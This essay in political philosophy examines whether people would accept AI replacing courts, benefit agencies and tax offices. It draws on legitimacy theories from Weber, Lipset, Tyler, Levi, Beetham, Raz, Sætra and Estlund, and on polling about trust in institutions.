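# Public trust, legitimacy and the replacement of institutions by AI: why people accept or resist it

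## Legitimacy, trust and what it means to replace an institution

In political science and philosophy, legitimacy is an institution's right to make decisions that bind people, or those people's belief that it has that right. Courts, parliaments, tax offices and benefit agencies all depend on it, since no government has enough police to force every decision on people who see no reason to comply. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of legitimacy in a new form because a government can now hand a decision to a machine that makes it better than the official did, or whose makers say it does. People might accept or resist the machine's decisions, and they might be right or wrong to do so.

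As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Michael Lowry also reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that a Google DeepMind model predicted the season's storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead.

A forecast binds nobody, though. A refusal of benefits does, and so does a court judgment.

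### Authority and trust

Authority is the recognised power to make decisions that bind others. In everyday speech, an authority is also someone who knows a lot, and the two senses are easy to confuse when the subject is a very knowledgeable machine. The entry *Authority* (2004) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them by the kind of reason each gives. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something. A government that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a reason to do something, and most theorists hold that this reason comes from who set the limit, whether or not 55 was the best limit. Authority also has a scope. A manager can decide which task employees do first, but not how they spend their Sundays.

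Trust is the expectation that a person, institution or system will act competently and in one's interest. Philosophers often define it more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting people means relying on them to be competent and willing to do what they are trusted to do, and being open to betrayal by them. Someone whose alarm clock fails is disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed her. By that standard it is doubtful whether anyone can trust an AI system rather than just rely on it, although some philosophers write about trust in robots. The broader definition covers both trust in this narrower sense and reliance, and a poll that asks people whether they trust AI will measure both.

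Doctors are widely trusted, but they have no right to command their patients. In Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), a telephone survey of 1,022 British adults, 85% said they trust doctors to tell the truth. Yet an adult with mental capacity may refuse whatever a doctor recommends, though patients cannot demand a treatment that the doctor thinks is against their interests (Gresham College lecture, 2021). *Unwise decisions* (Wheeler, 2016) describes C, a woman in her early fifties who refused dialysis after her kidneys failed. Her doctors expected her to need it for only six to twelve weeks and were cautiously optimistic about her kidneys, but she would quickly die without it. The court found that she had capacity, so the choice was hers, however irrational it looked to others. C's doctors may well have been right about her kidneys, which gave her a strong reason to believe them but did not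 entitle them to treat her without her consent.

The US Supreme Court is the reverse case, because many people rate it badly and still regard it as binding. In January 2026, Marquette Law School (2026) polled 1,003 American adults and found that 44% approved of how the Court was handling its job and 56% disapproved, while 82% said the president must obey its decisions. Approval had dropped from 66% in September 2020 to 38% in July 2022, but in ten polls since 2019 the share who said the president must obey never fell below 76%. The Court's ratings have not recovered. Conway (2026), in *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*, reported 43% approval in September, and Jones (2026), in *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low*, reported Gallup's July figure as 33%, the lowest in its 26-year trend.

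A job rating is only a rough measure of trust. Marquette Law School asked whether the president is required to obey a ruling, not whether respondents themselves are, and some may just have wanted this president restrained. Among Democrats, 17% approved of the Court and 90% said the president must obey it, but either respect for the Court or opposition to Donald Trump could explain that answer. The answers from independents and Republicans are better evidence of respect for the Court. Among independents, 26% approved of it and 79% said the president must obey it, and 76% of Republicans said the same about a president of their own party. In *Deconstructing public confidence in state courts*, Hamm cites earlier research with a similar finding, that people who had little confidence in a court could still be loyal enough not to want to abolish it.

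### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to an institution, that it has a right to decide and that they should obey it. The sociologist Max Weber thought that every system of authority rests on such a belief. Normative legitimacy is whether the institution has a right to rule, whatever people believe. According to the entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a widely held view is that a state can be an effective authority, with commands that people follow, and still lack the right it claims. The entry also cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who stresses that oppressed minorities often see, correctly, that the social order is unjust. A poll of the whole population could still show high perceived legitimacy in such a state.

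So surveys and experiments can show whether people would think an AI judge had a right to decide, but not whether it would actually have that right. Similarly, the sincere belief of a king's subjects did not prove that God had appointed him.

The political theorist David Beetham disagreed with Weber that people's belief in an institution's legitimacy makes its power legitimate. He argued that its power is legitimate when someone could justify it in terms of the beliefs people hold. The two tests usually give the same answer, but they can differ when people are mistaken about who is making the decision.

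Researchers also disagree about where perceived legitimacy ends and trust begins. Jackson and Gau (2015), in *Carving up concepts?*, note that the most influential definition in research on policing treats trust in the institution as part of its legitimacy, but they prefer to separate the two. They define legitimacy as the belief that an institution has properties that justify its power, together with the duty to obey that follows from this belief, and trust as a positive expectation about how its officials will behave. The two overlap if people judge the police as an institution by how individual officers use their power. An agency run by software would have few officers to judge, and it is not clear what people would judge it by instead.

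### Having a say, the process and the results

Political scientists who study the European Union distinguish three grounds for accepting a government's decisions. Input legitimacy rests on having a say, output legitimacy on results, and throughput legitimacy on how the decision is made. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued for adding throughput legitimacy, the newest of the three, because scholars had dealt mainly with the trade-off between participation and results and had neglected the process in between. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge that process by whether it is accountable, transparent, inclusive and open.

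These terms come from arguments about whole systems of government, but they apply reasonably well to a single case. Suppose a woman with a back injury claims disability benefit and the agency turns her down. Input legitimacy concerns her say in the rule that excluded her. She could vote for the parliament that made the rule, and she can press her representative to change it. Output legitimacy concerns how well the agency pays the people who qualify and refuses those who don't, in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. Throughput legitimacy concerns how the agency handled her claim, including whether the caseworker read the medical evidence, told her what counted against her, let her reply, and gave reasons she could take to a tribunal.

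If an AI replaced the caseworker and made half as many mistakes, output legitimacy should rise, at least if people could see the improvement. Input legitimacy may also change, even though parliament would still write the rule. A phrase such as "unable to work" leaves a lot to whoever applies it, so a contractor who sets the system's threshold would be settling part of what parliament left open. Throughput legitimacy could rise or fall. The system might answer her questions at any hour and explain its decisions at greater length than a busy caseworker would, or the agency might be unable to tell her why the system said no.

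The central question is how much legitimacy the extra accuracy can add. Schmidt and Wood report that scholars often assume input and output can offset each other, so that good results make up for a lack of participation and bad results matter little if citizens approved the policy. They argue that throughput, the quality of the process, works differently. A good process cannot compensate for bad results or a lack of participation, but a faulty one can cast doubt on both the politics and the results. If that is right, an agency that halves its errors but cannot explain its refusals may end up less legitimate. However, their argument concerns the standards for judging a government, and whether claimants actually judge an agency this way is an empirical question.

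### What people accept each institution for

The mix of grounds varies from one institution to the next, so what an AI would have to supply varies too.

Legislatures depend mostly on input legitimacy. Ipsos found that only 9% of Britons trust politicians to tell the truth and 14% trust government ministers to do so, but laws still bind everyone. Voters chose the legislators who passed those laws and can vote them out. An AI that wrote better statutes would not give voters that control.

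Agencies, such as a benefits office or a central bank, get their mandate indirectly, through the legislature, and people accept them largely for competence and even-handed administration. Sometimes people value their distance from politics. In Marquette's January poll, 76% said that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should be independent of political control. The case for a more capable substitute seems easiest for agencies, because public acceptance of them already depends so much on results.

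Courts depend heavily on throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair process, because half the people who leave a courtroom dislike the outcome and in many countries nobody voted for the judge. A court can still offer the loser a hearing, an impartial judge and reasons for the decision. British judges do well on the only measure of trust Ipsos used, with 78% of people trusting them to tell the truth.

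Unlike courts, professions such as medicine and engineering mostly advise. People go to them for their competence and their duty of care to clients. A patient who turns from her doctor to an AI has changed whose advice she believes and can change back, but a litigant whose judge is replaced by an AI cannot opt out. Evidence that patients like AI diagnosis is therefore of little use in predicting whether litigants would tolerate AI judgment. The distinction is not absolute, because doctors also help make decisions for patients who lack capacity, and in those cases the patient's refusal is no longer decisive.

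### From assistance to delegation

Assistance means that AI advises a human who decides, while delegation means that AI makes the decision itself. In practice there are at least four arrangements, which the disability claim can illustrate.

| Arrangement | What happens to the claim | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | The system gives a score or recommendation; a caseworker reads the file and decides | The caseworker |
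| AI drafts and a human signs | The system writes the decision and its reasons; a caseworker approves it or sends it back | The caseworker in law; in practice it depends how closely they read |
| AI decides, with appeal to a human | The system issues the decision; a claimant who objects can have a human look again | The system, unless the claimant appeals |
| AI decides alone | The system issues the decision and rules on any objection | The system |

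Formally, assistance becomes delegation when the system can issue a decision without a human signature. In practice, a heavy workload may turn assistance into delegation even when a person still signs. A caseworker who signs 200 drafts in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is not long enough to read a medical file. To overrule the system, she would also need access to the evidence and a supervisor who accepts the delay. Without enough time, the evidence and that support, her signature adds little, and the claimant receives the system's decision with her name on it.

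A right of appeal still leaves the system's first decision final for everyone who does not use it, and the claimants with the most at stake may be the least able to fill in another form.

These differences affect how far we can generalise from people's reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on trust observes that, perhaps after a certain threshold, the more you monitor and constrain someone, the less you trust them. A claimant who accepts an AI's advice because a caseworker checks it may be trusting the caseworker rather than the AI. In that case, her acceptance is weak evidence of how she would feel without the caseworker.

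### Replacement by formal decision and by drift

In replacement by formal decision, a government moves openly from assistance to delegation. For example, parliament passes a law under which an AI system decides disability claims from a certain date. Parliament debates the law first, the opposition can promise to repeal it, and in some countries a court can strike it down. People know what has changed and can vote accordingly.

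Replacement by drift can happen without anyone planning it, and it has no clear date. Suppose a caseworker reviews decisions drafted by an AI system. She keeps her job, title and signature, but each year the drafts improve and her caseload grows. She can approve a draft with a click but must explain any disagreement in writing. At some point, the system is in effect making the decisions.

Ministers have long signed letters that civil servants wrote, and some judges start from a clerk's draft. People mostly accept this, so signing someone else's work is not illegitimate in itself. But a clerk answers to a superior, can answer questions about the draft, and can lose a job over it. When an AI writes the draft, only the person who signed it is left to answer for it, and she may not know why it says what it does.

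Drift is also hard to detect from opinion data, because people can keep believing something after it stops being true. If claimants think a caseworker weighs their evidence, a poll could find that they consider the agency as legitimate as ever long after caseworkers have stopped weighing it. On Weber's view the agency's legitimacy would be unchanged, but on Beetham's it would be weakened, because the agency's power would no longer fit the beliefs on which people accept it. Surveys that ask whether an AI should replace judges or caseworkers also cover only formal replacement, so people could answer no every year and still end up with officials who sign what the system writes.

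## Theories of why people accept governing institutions

Sociologists and political scientists disagree about why people obey governments. Some stress belief in the law or loyalty to old institutions. Others stress good results, fair treatment, the behaviour of other taxpayers or habit. Nearly all of them were writing about human rulers, so we can only infer what their theories imply about AI. Several of these inferences conflict, so evidence can help us choose between the theories.

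### Weber: tradition, charisma and law

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept commands. Traditional authority rests on a belief that the old order is sacred, and people obey whoever holds power under it. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person's exceptional holiness, heroism or character. Legal authority (often called legal-rational) rests on a belief in the legality of rules and in the right of those appointed under them to give orders. Weber expected real governments to mix the three.

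An AI has no ancestry, so people who obey out of tradition would probably resist it however few errors it made. They might accept it if a traditional ruler adopted it and kept to the customary limits, since Weber thought that such a ruler's subjects rebel when he oversteps those limits. Charisma is harder to apply to an AI because Weber defined it as a quality of an individual person. A machine that performs apparent wonders might still attract devotion, but people seem likelier to accept an AI because a leader they are devoted to vouched for it.

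Legal authority matters most for courts and agencies. People under this kind of authority obey impersonal rules, and obey an official only within the limits of the office. Weber's ideal official is chosen for technical qualifications, draws a salary, puts decisions in writing, and works without hatred or passion, so that everyone in the same situation gets the same treatment. Weber described bureaucracy as "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge" and thought it more precise, stable and reliable than any other form of administration.

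By that list, software looks like the official that bureaucracies have always tried to produce, because it has no relatives to favour and can record every step it takes. If people obey the rules rather than the official who applies them, replacing that official with software should not trouble them much.

However, an AI official could fail to meet other items on Weber's list. Offices form a hierarchy in which people can appeal or complain to a higher office, and each official is subject to discipline. When an agency refuses a disability claim, a senior officer can reverse the decision and reprimand the caseworker. Nobody can usefully reprimand software, and although someone can correct it, the claimant has to know who that is and be able to reach them.

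Weber took law to be a consistent system of abstract rules, normally made deliberately, which officials apply to particular cases. An AI system trained on 100,000 past decisions may pick up patterns that no legislature enacted. If claimants from one district usually lost, and the system counts that against the next claimant from there, it is not applying the law, even if its predictions are usually right. A system that cites the statute and shows how it applies to the facts comes much closer to what Weber described.

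Ownership could be a further difficulty, because an agency that rents its decision system from a company returns part of its administration to private ownership. In Weber's account, officials in a modern bureaucracy do not own the means of administration, and he thought the sale or leasing of offices was foreign to it.

In Weber's theory, legal authority depends on offices as well as rules. An AI could therefore apply the law perfectly in each decision and still undermine legal authority if no named office answers for the system, hears appeals and has the power to overrule it. If such an office exists, the theory predicts that people who believe in the law will mostly accept the AI.

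The prediction doesn't extend to the heads of government, though. Weber observed that ministers and presidents are the only office-holders in a modern state who need no technical qualifications, and concluded that the head of a bureaucracy is never purely bureaucratic. Greater competence is therefore a reason to replace caseworkers, but a poor reason to replace ministers, who are not chosen for their competence. Weber also thought that trained officials usually get their way because the minister doesn't know enough to overrule them. A minister who depended on an AI would presumably be in an even weaker position.

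### Lipset: legitimacy and effectiveness

In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset used the democracies that went through the Depression to examine whether good results can make up for a lack of legitimacy. He defined effectiveness as how well a political system performs the functions that most people, and powerful groups such as the army, expect of it. He defined legitimacy as the system's capacity to maintain the belief that its institutions are the proper ones for the society. A system can be high or low on each, which gives four combinations.

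| | Effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| High legitimacy | A: the United States, Sweden and Britain. Stable. | B: legitimate democracies during the Depression. They stayed democratic. |
| Low legitimacy | C: Germany and Austria in the late 1920s. They survived while they performed. | D: Germany and Austria in the 1930s. Democracy broke down. |

In the late 1920s, governments were performing reasonably well both in democracies with high legitimacy and in those with low legitimacy. When the economy collapsed and governments became less effective, the countries with high legitimacy kept their democracies, while those with low legitimacy lost them. Spain, where legitimacy was also low, lost its democracy too, and France narrowly escaped. According to Lipset, much of the German army, civil service and aristocracy had rejected the Weimar Republic because its symbols and values contradicted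 their own, so good performance would not have won them over.

Lipset's evidence is weaker for France. He wrote that the military defeat of 1940, after which many French people supported a collaborationist regime, proved conclusively that French democracy had been low in legitimacy. But if we judge a government's legitimacy by whether people stood by it, we can't then use its legitimacy to explain why they did or didn't. The German case is better evidence because powerful groups had rejected the republic before it failed.

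An AI that replaced a court or an agency purely because it made better decisions would start in box C, effective but not legitimate. It would look secure for as long as it worked. After a serious failure, such as a year of wrongly stopped benefits, it would fall into box D, neither effective nor legitimate. A human agency with the same record might only fall into box B, ineffective but still legitimate. Lipset's own example of box C is a well-governed colony, which he thought less stable in the short run than a poorly performing government that people regard as their own.

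He thought a system in box C could become legitimate if it stayed effective for several generations, and that this had happened in the United States and Switzerland. Few software systems would stay in use that long.

Lipset also noticed that ten of the twelve stable democracies in Europe and the English-speaking world were monarchies. He argued that aristocrats and churchgoers who disliked democracy stayed loyal to a system that kept the crown. With only twelve countries, other explanations are possible, and Lipset himself pointed out that Italy turned fascist despite being a monarchy. But the idea carries over easily to AI. People attached to the courts might accept AI judgment more readily if the judge, the robe and the courtroom stayed, as they would under replacement by drift, while a machine did most of the work behind them.

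### Easton: loyalty and satisfaction

Lipset's boxes describe whole countries, but the political scientist David Easton made a similar distinction within the attitudes of individual citizens, which he defended in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is satisfaction with what the current office-holders do. Diffuse support is loyalty to the institution itself, a reserve of goodwill that helps it survive decisions people dislike. The US Supreme Court seems to have such a reserve, since most Americans kept saying that the president must obey it while its approval fell.

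A new AI institution would have no reserve of goodwill, so Easton's theory predicts that it would lose more support than a human court that made the same mistake. People annoyed by a court's decision can still support the court because they respect courts in general, but their support for the AI would depend only on its results.

How long an AI would need to build up loyalty depends on how people acquire it. If they acquire it in childhood and keep it, an AI would need a generation that grew up with it. *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* tested this idea with two rounds of interviews with the same West Germans between 1974 and 1976. It found no support for the hypothesis that loyalty learned early resists change in adulthood, and some support for the view that loyalty responds to how satisfied people are. The study covered only one country over two years, but if its findings hold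 more widely, adults could become loyal to an AI fairly quickly, and human institutions would lose the loyalty they have built up more easily than Easton's distinction suggests.

### When results are all there is

Some rulers rely on what political scientists call performance legitimacy, meaning that people accept them because they deliver growth, order or services. This is the theory most favourable to AI. If people care about results, they should welcome AI that produces better ones, and those who resist should be people who doubt the results or are worse off because of them.

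Acceptance based on good results lasts only as long as the results do. The political scientist Margaret Levi noted recent research suggesting that the more people expect from government, the more brittle their trust in it becomes (Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*). A government that promises an AI system will make far fewer mistakes raises the standard by which people will judge the system. If ministers promise to cut errors by 80% and the system cuts them by 20%, it can disappoint people even though it makes fewer errors than caseworkers did.

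A better AI model may come out next year, and on a strict performance theory, people who accepted the old one for being the best would then have no reason to go on accepting it. A litigant who lost under the old model could fairly say that the newer one would have decided otherwise. Kings and parliaments don't have this problem, and human courts avoid it because nobody claims that the judge assigned to a case is the best one available.

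Levi goes further and argues that good results are not enough for legitimacy even while they last. She wrote in 2019 that the governments of the United States and Britain were still largely trustworthy by objective standards, but that people questioned their legitimacy because they disputed how Donald Trump had come to office and whether a referendum was the right way to decide on Brexit. She concluded that trustworthy government is at best necessary for legitimacy and never sufficient. People also want an accepted justification for who holds power.

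### Tyler: fair procedures

The psychologist Tom Tyler thought that people care more about how an authority treats them than about what they get from it. The main evidence comes from the study behind his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which Hamilton reviewed in *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991). In spring 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents and asked them about the police and the courts, their recent experiences with either, and how far they complied with the law. A year later, they reinterviewed a random 804 of them.

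The second round made this a panel study, which follows the same people over time, so Tyler could see whether people's views of the authorities changed after they had dealt with them. That analysis covered only respondents who had been in contact with the police or courts and had a stake in the outcome. There were 652 in the first round and 291 in the second.

Tyler summarised the results a decade later in *Obeying the Law in America*. People's own sense of right and wrong had the strongest influence on whether they obeyed the law. The belief that the authorities were entitled to obedience came second, and the risk of punishment had the least influence. Whether people thought the authorities were legitimate depended on whether they thought the procedures were fair.

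Judges at Chicago's traffic court often dismissed minor cases when the driver turned up, because they thought coming to court was punishment enough. The drivers left with no fine and no record, but when Tyler interviewed them, he consistently found that they were angry. They had wanted to show their evidence and hear a decision on it.

If Tyler is right, an AI that decides accurately but gives no hearing will annoy even some of the people it decides in favour of. People's reactions to an AI that does give a hearing are harder to predict. Tyler lists four things people usually look for in a procedure: a chance to give their side, neutrality, respect, and a sense that the authority considered their needs and dealt with them honestly. Software could do well on neutrality if it applied the same rule to every case. It could also let a claimant explain her back injury at any hour and for as long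 as she wanted, which no tribunal will. Later experiments on hearings by machines examine whether people feel respected or considered by them.

Tyler's Chicago respondents reported their own compliance over the telephone, and people may not admit to breaking the law. Hamilton admired the study but warned that other causal models might fit the same data, and that the panel results, which came from the smallest samples, most needed replication. She also doubted that fair procedure would be enough in severe hardship, and suggested that letting people speak freely about a food shortage may not help a government for long.

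Later researchers have questioned whether fair treatment causes compliance. According to *The limits of procedural justice*, three decades of work had shown convincingly that perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy are correlated, but had provided little evidence that making policing fairer would substantially improve cooperation. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) reviewed the newer studies and reached a similar conclusion about crime, though they found encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes and that some kinds of community policing improve how citizens see the police. *Legitimacy versus morality*, a study in China, found that legitimacy influenced obedience to some groups of laws but not others, while the severity of punishment mattered for all of them. There too, fair procedure was the factor most strongly linked to legitimacy.

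The link between fair procedure and perceived legitimacy therefore looks more reliable than the link between legitimacy and obedience. A government whose AI tribunal gave people fair hearings could reasonably hope that they would see it as more legitimate, but it would have less reason to expect them to break fewer laws.

### Levi: paying when others pay

The drivers Tyler studied were judging how a court had treated them. Taxpayers also have to judge how the state treats everyone else, since paying in full feels foolish when others don't. Levi calls paying tax quasi-voluntary compliance because the law requires it and people can be penalised for refusing, but they pay willingly if the government keeps its promises, acts fairly by the standards of its time and punishes free-riders.

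*Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) gives examples of how people's acceptance of a tax depends on how it is collected. Britain introduced its first income tax only once people were convinced that the money would reach the treasury and not officials' pockets. In Australia in the 1970s, workers who had tax withheld from their pay protested as much against the ease with which the well-off evaded tax as against their own taxes.

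The same paper combined Levi's theory with Tyler's and tested the result on a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. A government counted as trustworthy if its leaders had good motives, its administration was competent and it delivered services. Respondents who saw their government as more trustworthy, or its procedures as fairer, were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. But the survey was done only once, so a generally favourable view of government could explain both sets of answers. It also measured willingness to obey, not whether people paid their taxes.

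An AI tax office could check every return, including the complicated ones in which rich people hide income. That could give honest taxpayers much better grounds for thinking that others were paying too, which is one of Levi's conditions. Levi's theory predicts that these taxpayers would welcome it. But if the government used the AI mainly on wage earners, because their records are simpler, the theory predicts protests like those in Australia.

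The AI would do less for the other conditions. It could not guarantee that the government will spend the money on schools, and people who think their rulers are corrupt would have little reason to welcome a more efficient tax collector. Levi and colleagues suggest that leaders become credible by accepting limits on their power, such as a parliament that controls the budget. A government could similarly limit its control over an AI, for instance by requiring a parliamentary vote to change the AI's thresholds. On this theory, such a limit might increase acceptance more than making the AI more accurate.

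### Beetham: rules, shared beliefs and consent

Levi's point that people want a justification for who holds power is close to Beetham's theory. She lists his three conditions for legitimate power: it must conform to established rules, those rules must be justifiable by beliefs that the powerful and the subordinate share, and there must be evidence that the subordinate consent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beetham objects that Weber relies on belief alone and leaves out people's second-order beliefs, meaning their views about what an institution must be like to deserve acceptance. The entry adds that some scholars read Weber differently. If 80% of people say that an AI court is legitimate, that largely settles the matter on the usual reading of Weber. Beetham would also ask what those people think a court has to do, and whether the AI court does it. If they believe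 that a judge must understand what prison is like, and the system doesn't, then its legitimacy is weak despite the poll and could collapse when people find out.

For the disability agency, Beetham's legal condition is the easiest to meet, because parliament can pass a law that lets an AI decide claims. His condition of shared beliefs is harder to meet. Many people believe that the most competent candidate should get the job, which favours the AI, but many, often the same people, also believe that a person should answer to others for decisions about their lives. Beetham's theory gives no clear verdict when shared beliefs conflict, which is a weakness, but it does predict that acceptance will depend on which belief the situation brings to mind.

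Beetham looks for evidence of consent in what people do. Claimants who were offered a caseworker but chose the AI would provide some evidence, as would voters who elected a party that had promised to introduce the AI. Claimants who received a letter from the AI and did not complain would provide very little.

### Stealth democracy: deciders with nothing to gain

The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse doubted that most people want much say in government. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), which drew on a national survey and focus groups, they argued that many Americans dislike politics itself. These people assume that everyone wants roughly the same things, so they see debate as bickering and compromise as selling out. They suspect that politicians are in it for themselves. They want somebody competent and disinterested to make the decisions without bothering them, with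 democratic controls kept for emergencies. Only a minority in the survey agreed that government would run better if unelected experts or business people made the decisions.

An AI seems to suit people with these views because it has no donors, career or seat to defend. They would probably accept it more readily than almost anyone, even for legislation, where replacement looked hardest because laws depend on voters having a say. But their acceptance depends on believing that nobody profits, so it would probably fall sharply if they learned that the company behind the system, or the party that commissioned it, had biased its decisions.

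Hibbing and Theiss-Morse seem to contradict Tyler, who found that people value the chance to be heard. Both could be right if people want a hearing in their own case but are happy to leave general rules to others. If so, the public might tolerate an AI that drafts the tax code but object to one that hears tax appeals. A strict input theory predicts the opposite, because people had a vote on the law but never on their own cases.

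### Habit

People often obey without any of these reasons in mind. Weber himself noted that motives for obedience range from habit to careful calculation, and that people may submit because they are helpless and see no acceptable alternative. He also observed that a bureaucracy normally carries on much as before after a revolution or under enemy occupation, and the public presumably keeps following the same procedures.

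If people accept institutions out of habit, human institutions now have the advantage, since few people have ever imagined a court without a judge. Once an AI had been in place for some years, people would be used to it and accept it for the same reason. The theory predicts that opposition will peak around the time of the change and then fade, even if the system gets no better. If opposition fades only where results improve, habit is the wrong explanation.

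A single poll can't easily distinguish habit from real support, because people who see no alternative may give the same answers as people who are loyal. The difference should appear once people see an alternative. If a neighbouring region brought back human caseworkers and claimants there were happier, people who had accepted the AI out of habit could quickly change their minds. Rulers who no longer needed the public's cooperation might not care whether acceptance was habitual or sincere.

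### What each theory predicts

An AI that is clearly more accurate than the institution it replaces but gives people no hearing would best test these theories against each other. Performance legitimacy predicts that people will accept it, while Tyler's theory predicts that many will not. An AI that works well for years and then fails badly would test Lipset's and Easton's theories, which predict that it will lose more support than a human institution with the same record.

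| Theory | Who accepts the AI | Who resists | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber, legal authority | People who believe in the law, if an office answers for the system | Those who can find no rule behind a decision and nobody to appeal to | Adding or removing a responsible office and a right of appeal |
| Performance legitimacy | Anyone who sees better results | Those who doubt the results or lose by them | A visible failure, or a better rival |
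| Lipset and Easton | Most people, while it works | Groups loyal to the old institution | A crisis; keeping the old symbols; decades of good results |
| Tyler | People who feel they had a fair hearing, including losers | People denied a hearing, including some winners | A change in procedure, with the same accuracy |
| Levi | Taxpayers who think it catches everyone | Those who think it spares the rich or serves corrupt rulers | Proof that others pay; binding limits on the rulers |
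| Beetham | People whose beliefs about who should decide fit the AI | People who believe a human must answer for the decision | Learning how it really decides; a real chance to choose |
| Stealth democracy | People who dislike politics and distrust politicians | People who enjoy politics or see real conflicts of values | Evidence that somebody profits |
| Habit | Those who have grown used to it | Those who remember the change | Seeing an alternative work |

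## Whether better decisions would give an AI a right to rule

An AI that governs well is a difficult case for theories of normative legitimacy, because many objections to unelected rulers are objections to bad government.

Suppose a parliament has always set income tax rates itself, until an AI designs a schedule that brings in the same revenue. Five years later, national income is higher and the gap between rich and poor is smaller than under the old rates, and economists from the government and the opposition agree that the AI's schedule is the reason. Would this record give the AI a right to set the rates, and taxpayers a duty to pay them? The example has some basis in research. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) cites the AI Economist, a system whose tax policies raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulation.

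### Authority as a service

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that legitimate authorities serve the people they direct. His normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a 1986 book, describes the normal way to show that one person has authority over another. We have to show that the second person is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to her (not counting the directives themselves) if she accepts the first person's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. If the thesis holds, the directive replaces some of her own reasons, so she should not weigh it against them again.

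A taxpayer already has reasons to help pay for hospitals and roads, and to pay her fair share. To work out that share herself, she would need to know what the government needs, what everyone else earns and how they would react to each tax rate. She would get closer to her fair share by paying the amount set in the AI's tax schedule. On Raz's view, she should then pay that amount, and not deduct 5% because she thinks the rate for her band is too high.

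The same reasoning supports parliament's schedule, which is also better than her guesswork. Raz compares an authority with the subject's own judgment, so his thesis does not settle which of two competent authorities she should follow. The AI also could not gain authority just by publishing a better table of rates. Raz treats legitimate authority as a kind of effective authority, one that gets people to act. While the tax office collects at parliament's rates, the AI's table is only advice, and somebody would have to put the AI in charge before its accuracy could give it authority.

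The argument assumes that the AI can judge reasons about taxation better than people can. This is plausible for a question such as whether a top rate of 70% would bring in less revenue than one of 60%, but much less plausible for how much growth a country should give up for equality. *Political Authority and Expertise* defends Raz's view that expertise can be a basis for political authority, but adds that expertise on complex political issues is often not robust enough, so accountability still matters.

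Raz's thesis applies equally to an AI and a committee of economists. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people need only assess an authority's track record, without following its reasoning, which would suit an opaque AI. Rost also reads Raz as requiring that people be able to assess that record independently. Taxpayers could do so if a separate office compiled the statistics, but not if the AI did. On this theory, a vote to delegate would be needed only to put the AI in charge, not to give it a right to rule. Voters who revoked its mandate while it was still making better decisions would be mistaken.

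### Sætra's technocracy of AI

Sætra argues from three premises. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those are. It should adopt the policies that are best by that standard. In some areas, AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies. Sætra's preliminary conclusion is that AI should have the power to do so.

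He tests it on a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies that beat those of human experts in rigorous tests. Nobody has found a major error, and nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra then answers five objections:

- People may need politics in order to flourish. Most take little part in it now, and they could still debate the country's goals.
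- They may reject a government in which they have no part. Setting the goals would give them one.
- Machines may be incapable of morality. They already influence decisions about bail and loans, and what matters is that some human is responsible.
- Nobody can follow the reasoning. Politicians can't follow all of their experts' reasoning either, and could judge the results.
- Nobody is to blame for mistakes. A human council or the manufacturer could be made to answer for them.

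The conclusion doesn't follow from the second premise. If the AI finds the best tax schedule, parliament can vote to adopt it without giving the AI any power. Sætra needs a further premise, perhaps that members of parliament would spoil the schedule with exemptions for industries in their own districts. That may well be true, but it is a claim about parliaments and would need its own evidence.

Sætra's division between goals and means is also hard to maintain in taxation. Suppose parliament asks for more growth and less inequality, and the AI finds two tax schedules that do better than the current one on both. One raises national income by 3% and the incomes of the poorest fifth by 4%, while the other raises them by 1% and 9%. Choosing between them is a political decision, and the AI will make it unless parliament has fixed the trade-off in advance. Parliament could avoid this by asking for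 both schedules and picking one, but then the AI would be only an adviser.

Sætra thinks AI escapes some objections to human technocrats because they have interests of their own, but he concedes that an AI's makers build their values into it and often want a profit. A vote that could revoke the AI's authority would fit his proposal well, since he requires democratic control of the goals, human supervision and a way to scale the system back. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that democracies always contain some technocracy but should be wary of going "all out".

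### Knowing best and being boss

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate about whether economists should have extra votes.

Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that knowing the truth doesn't by itself give people a right to rule. If it did, the followers of whichever religion is true could govern everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt it. He concludes that authority needs a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. Qualified views can be mistaken, but not crazy or vicious.

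A voter who thinks governments should not narrow the gap between rich and poor may be wrong, but she is not crazy or vicious. She can accept every statistic about the AI's schedule and still deny that it is better. If her view qualifies, the AI's success cannot justify its authority.

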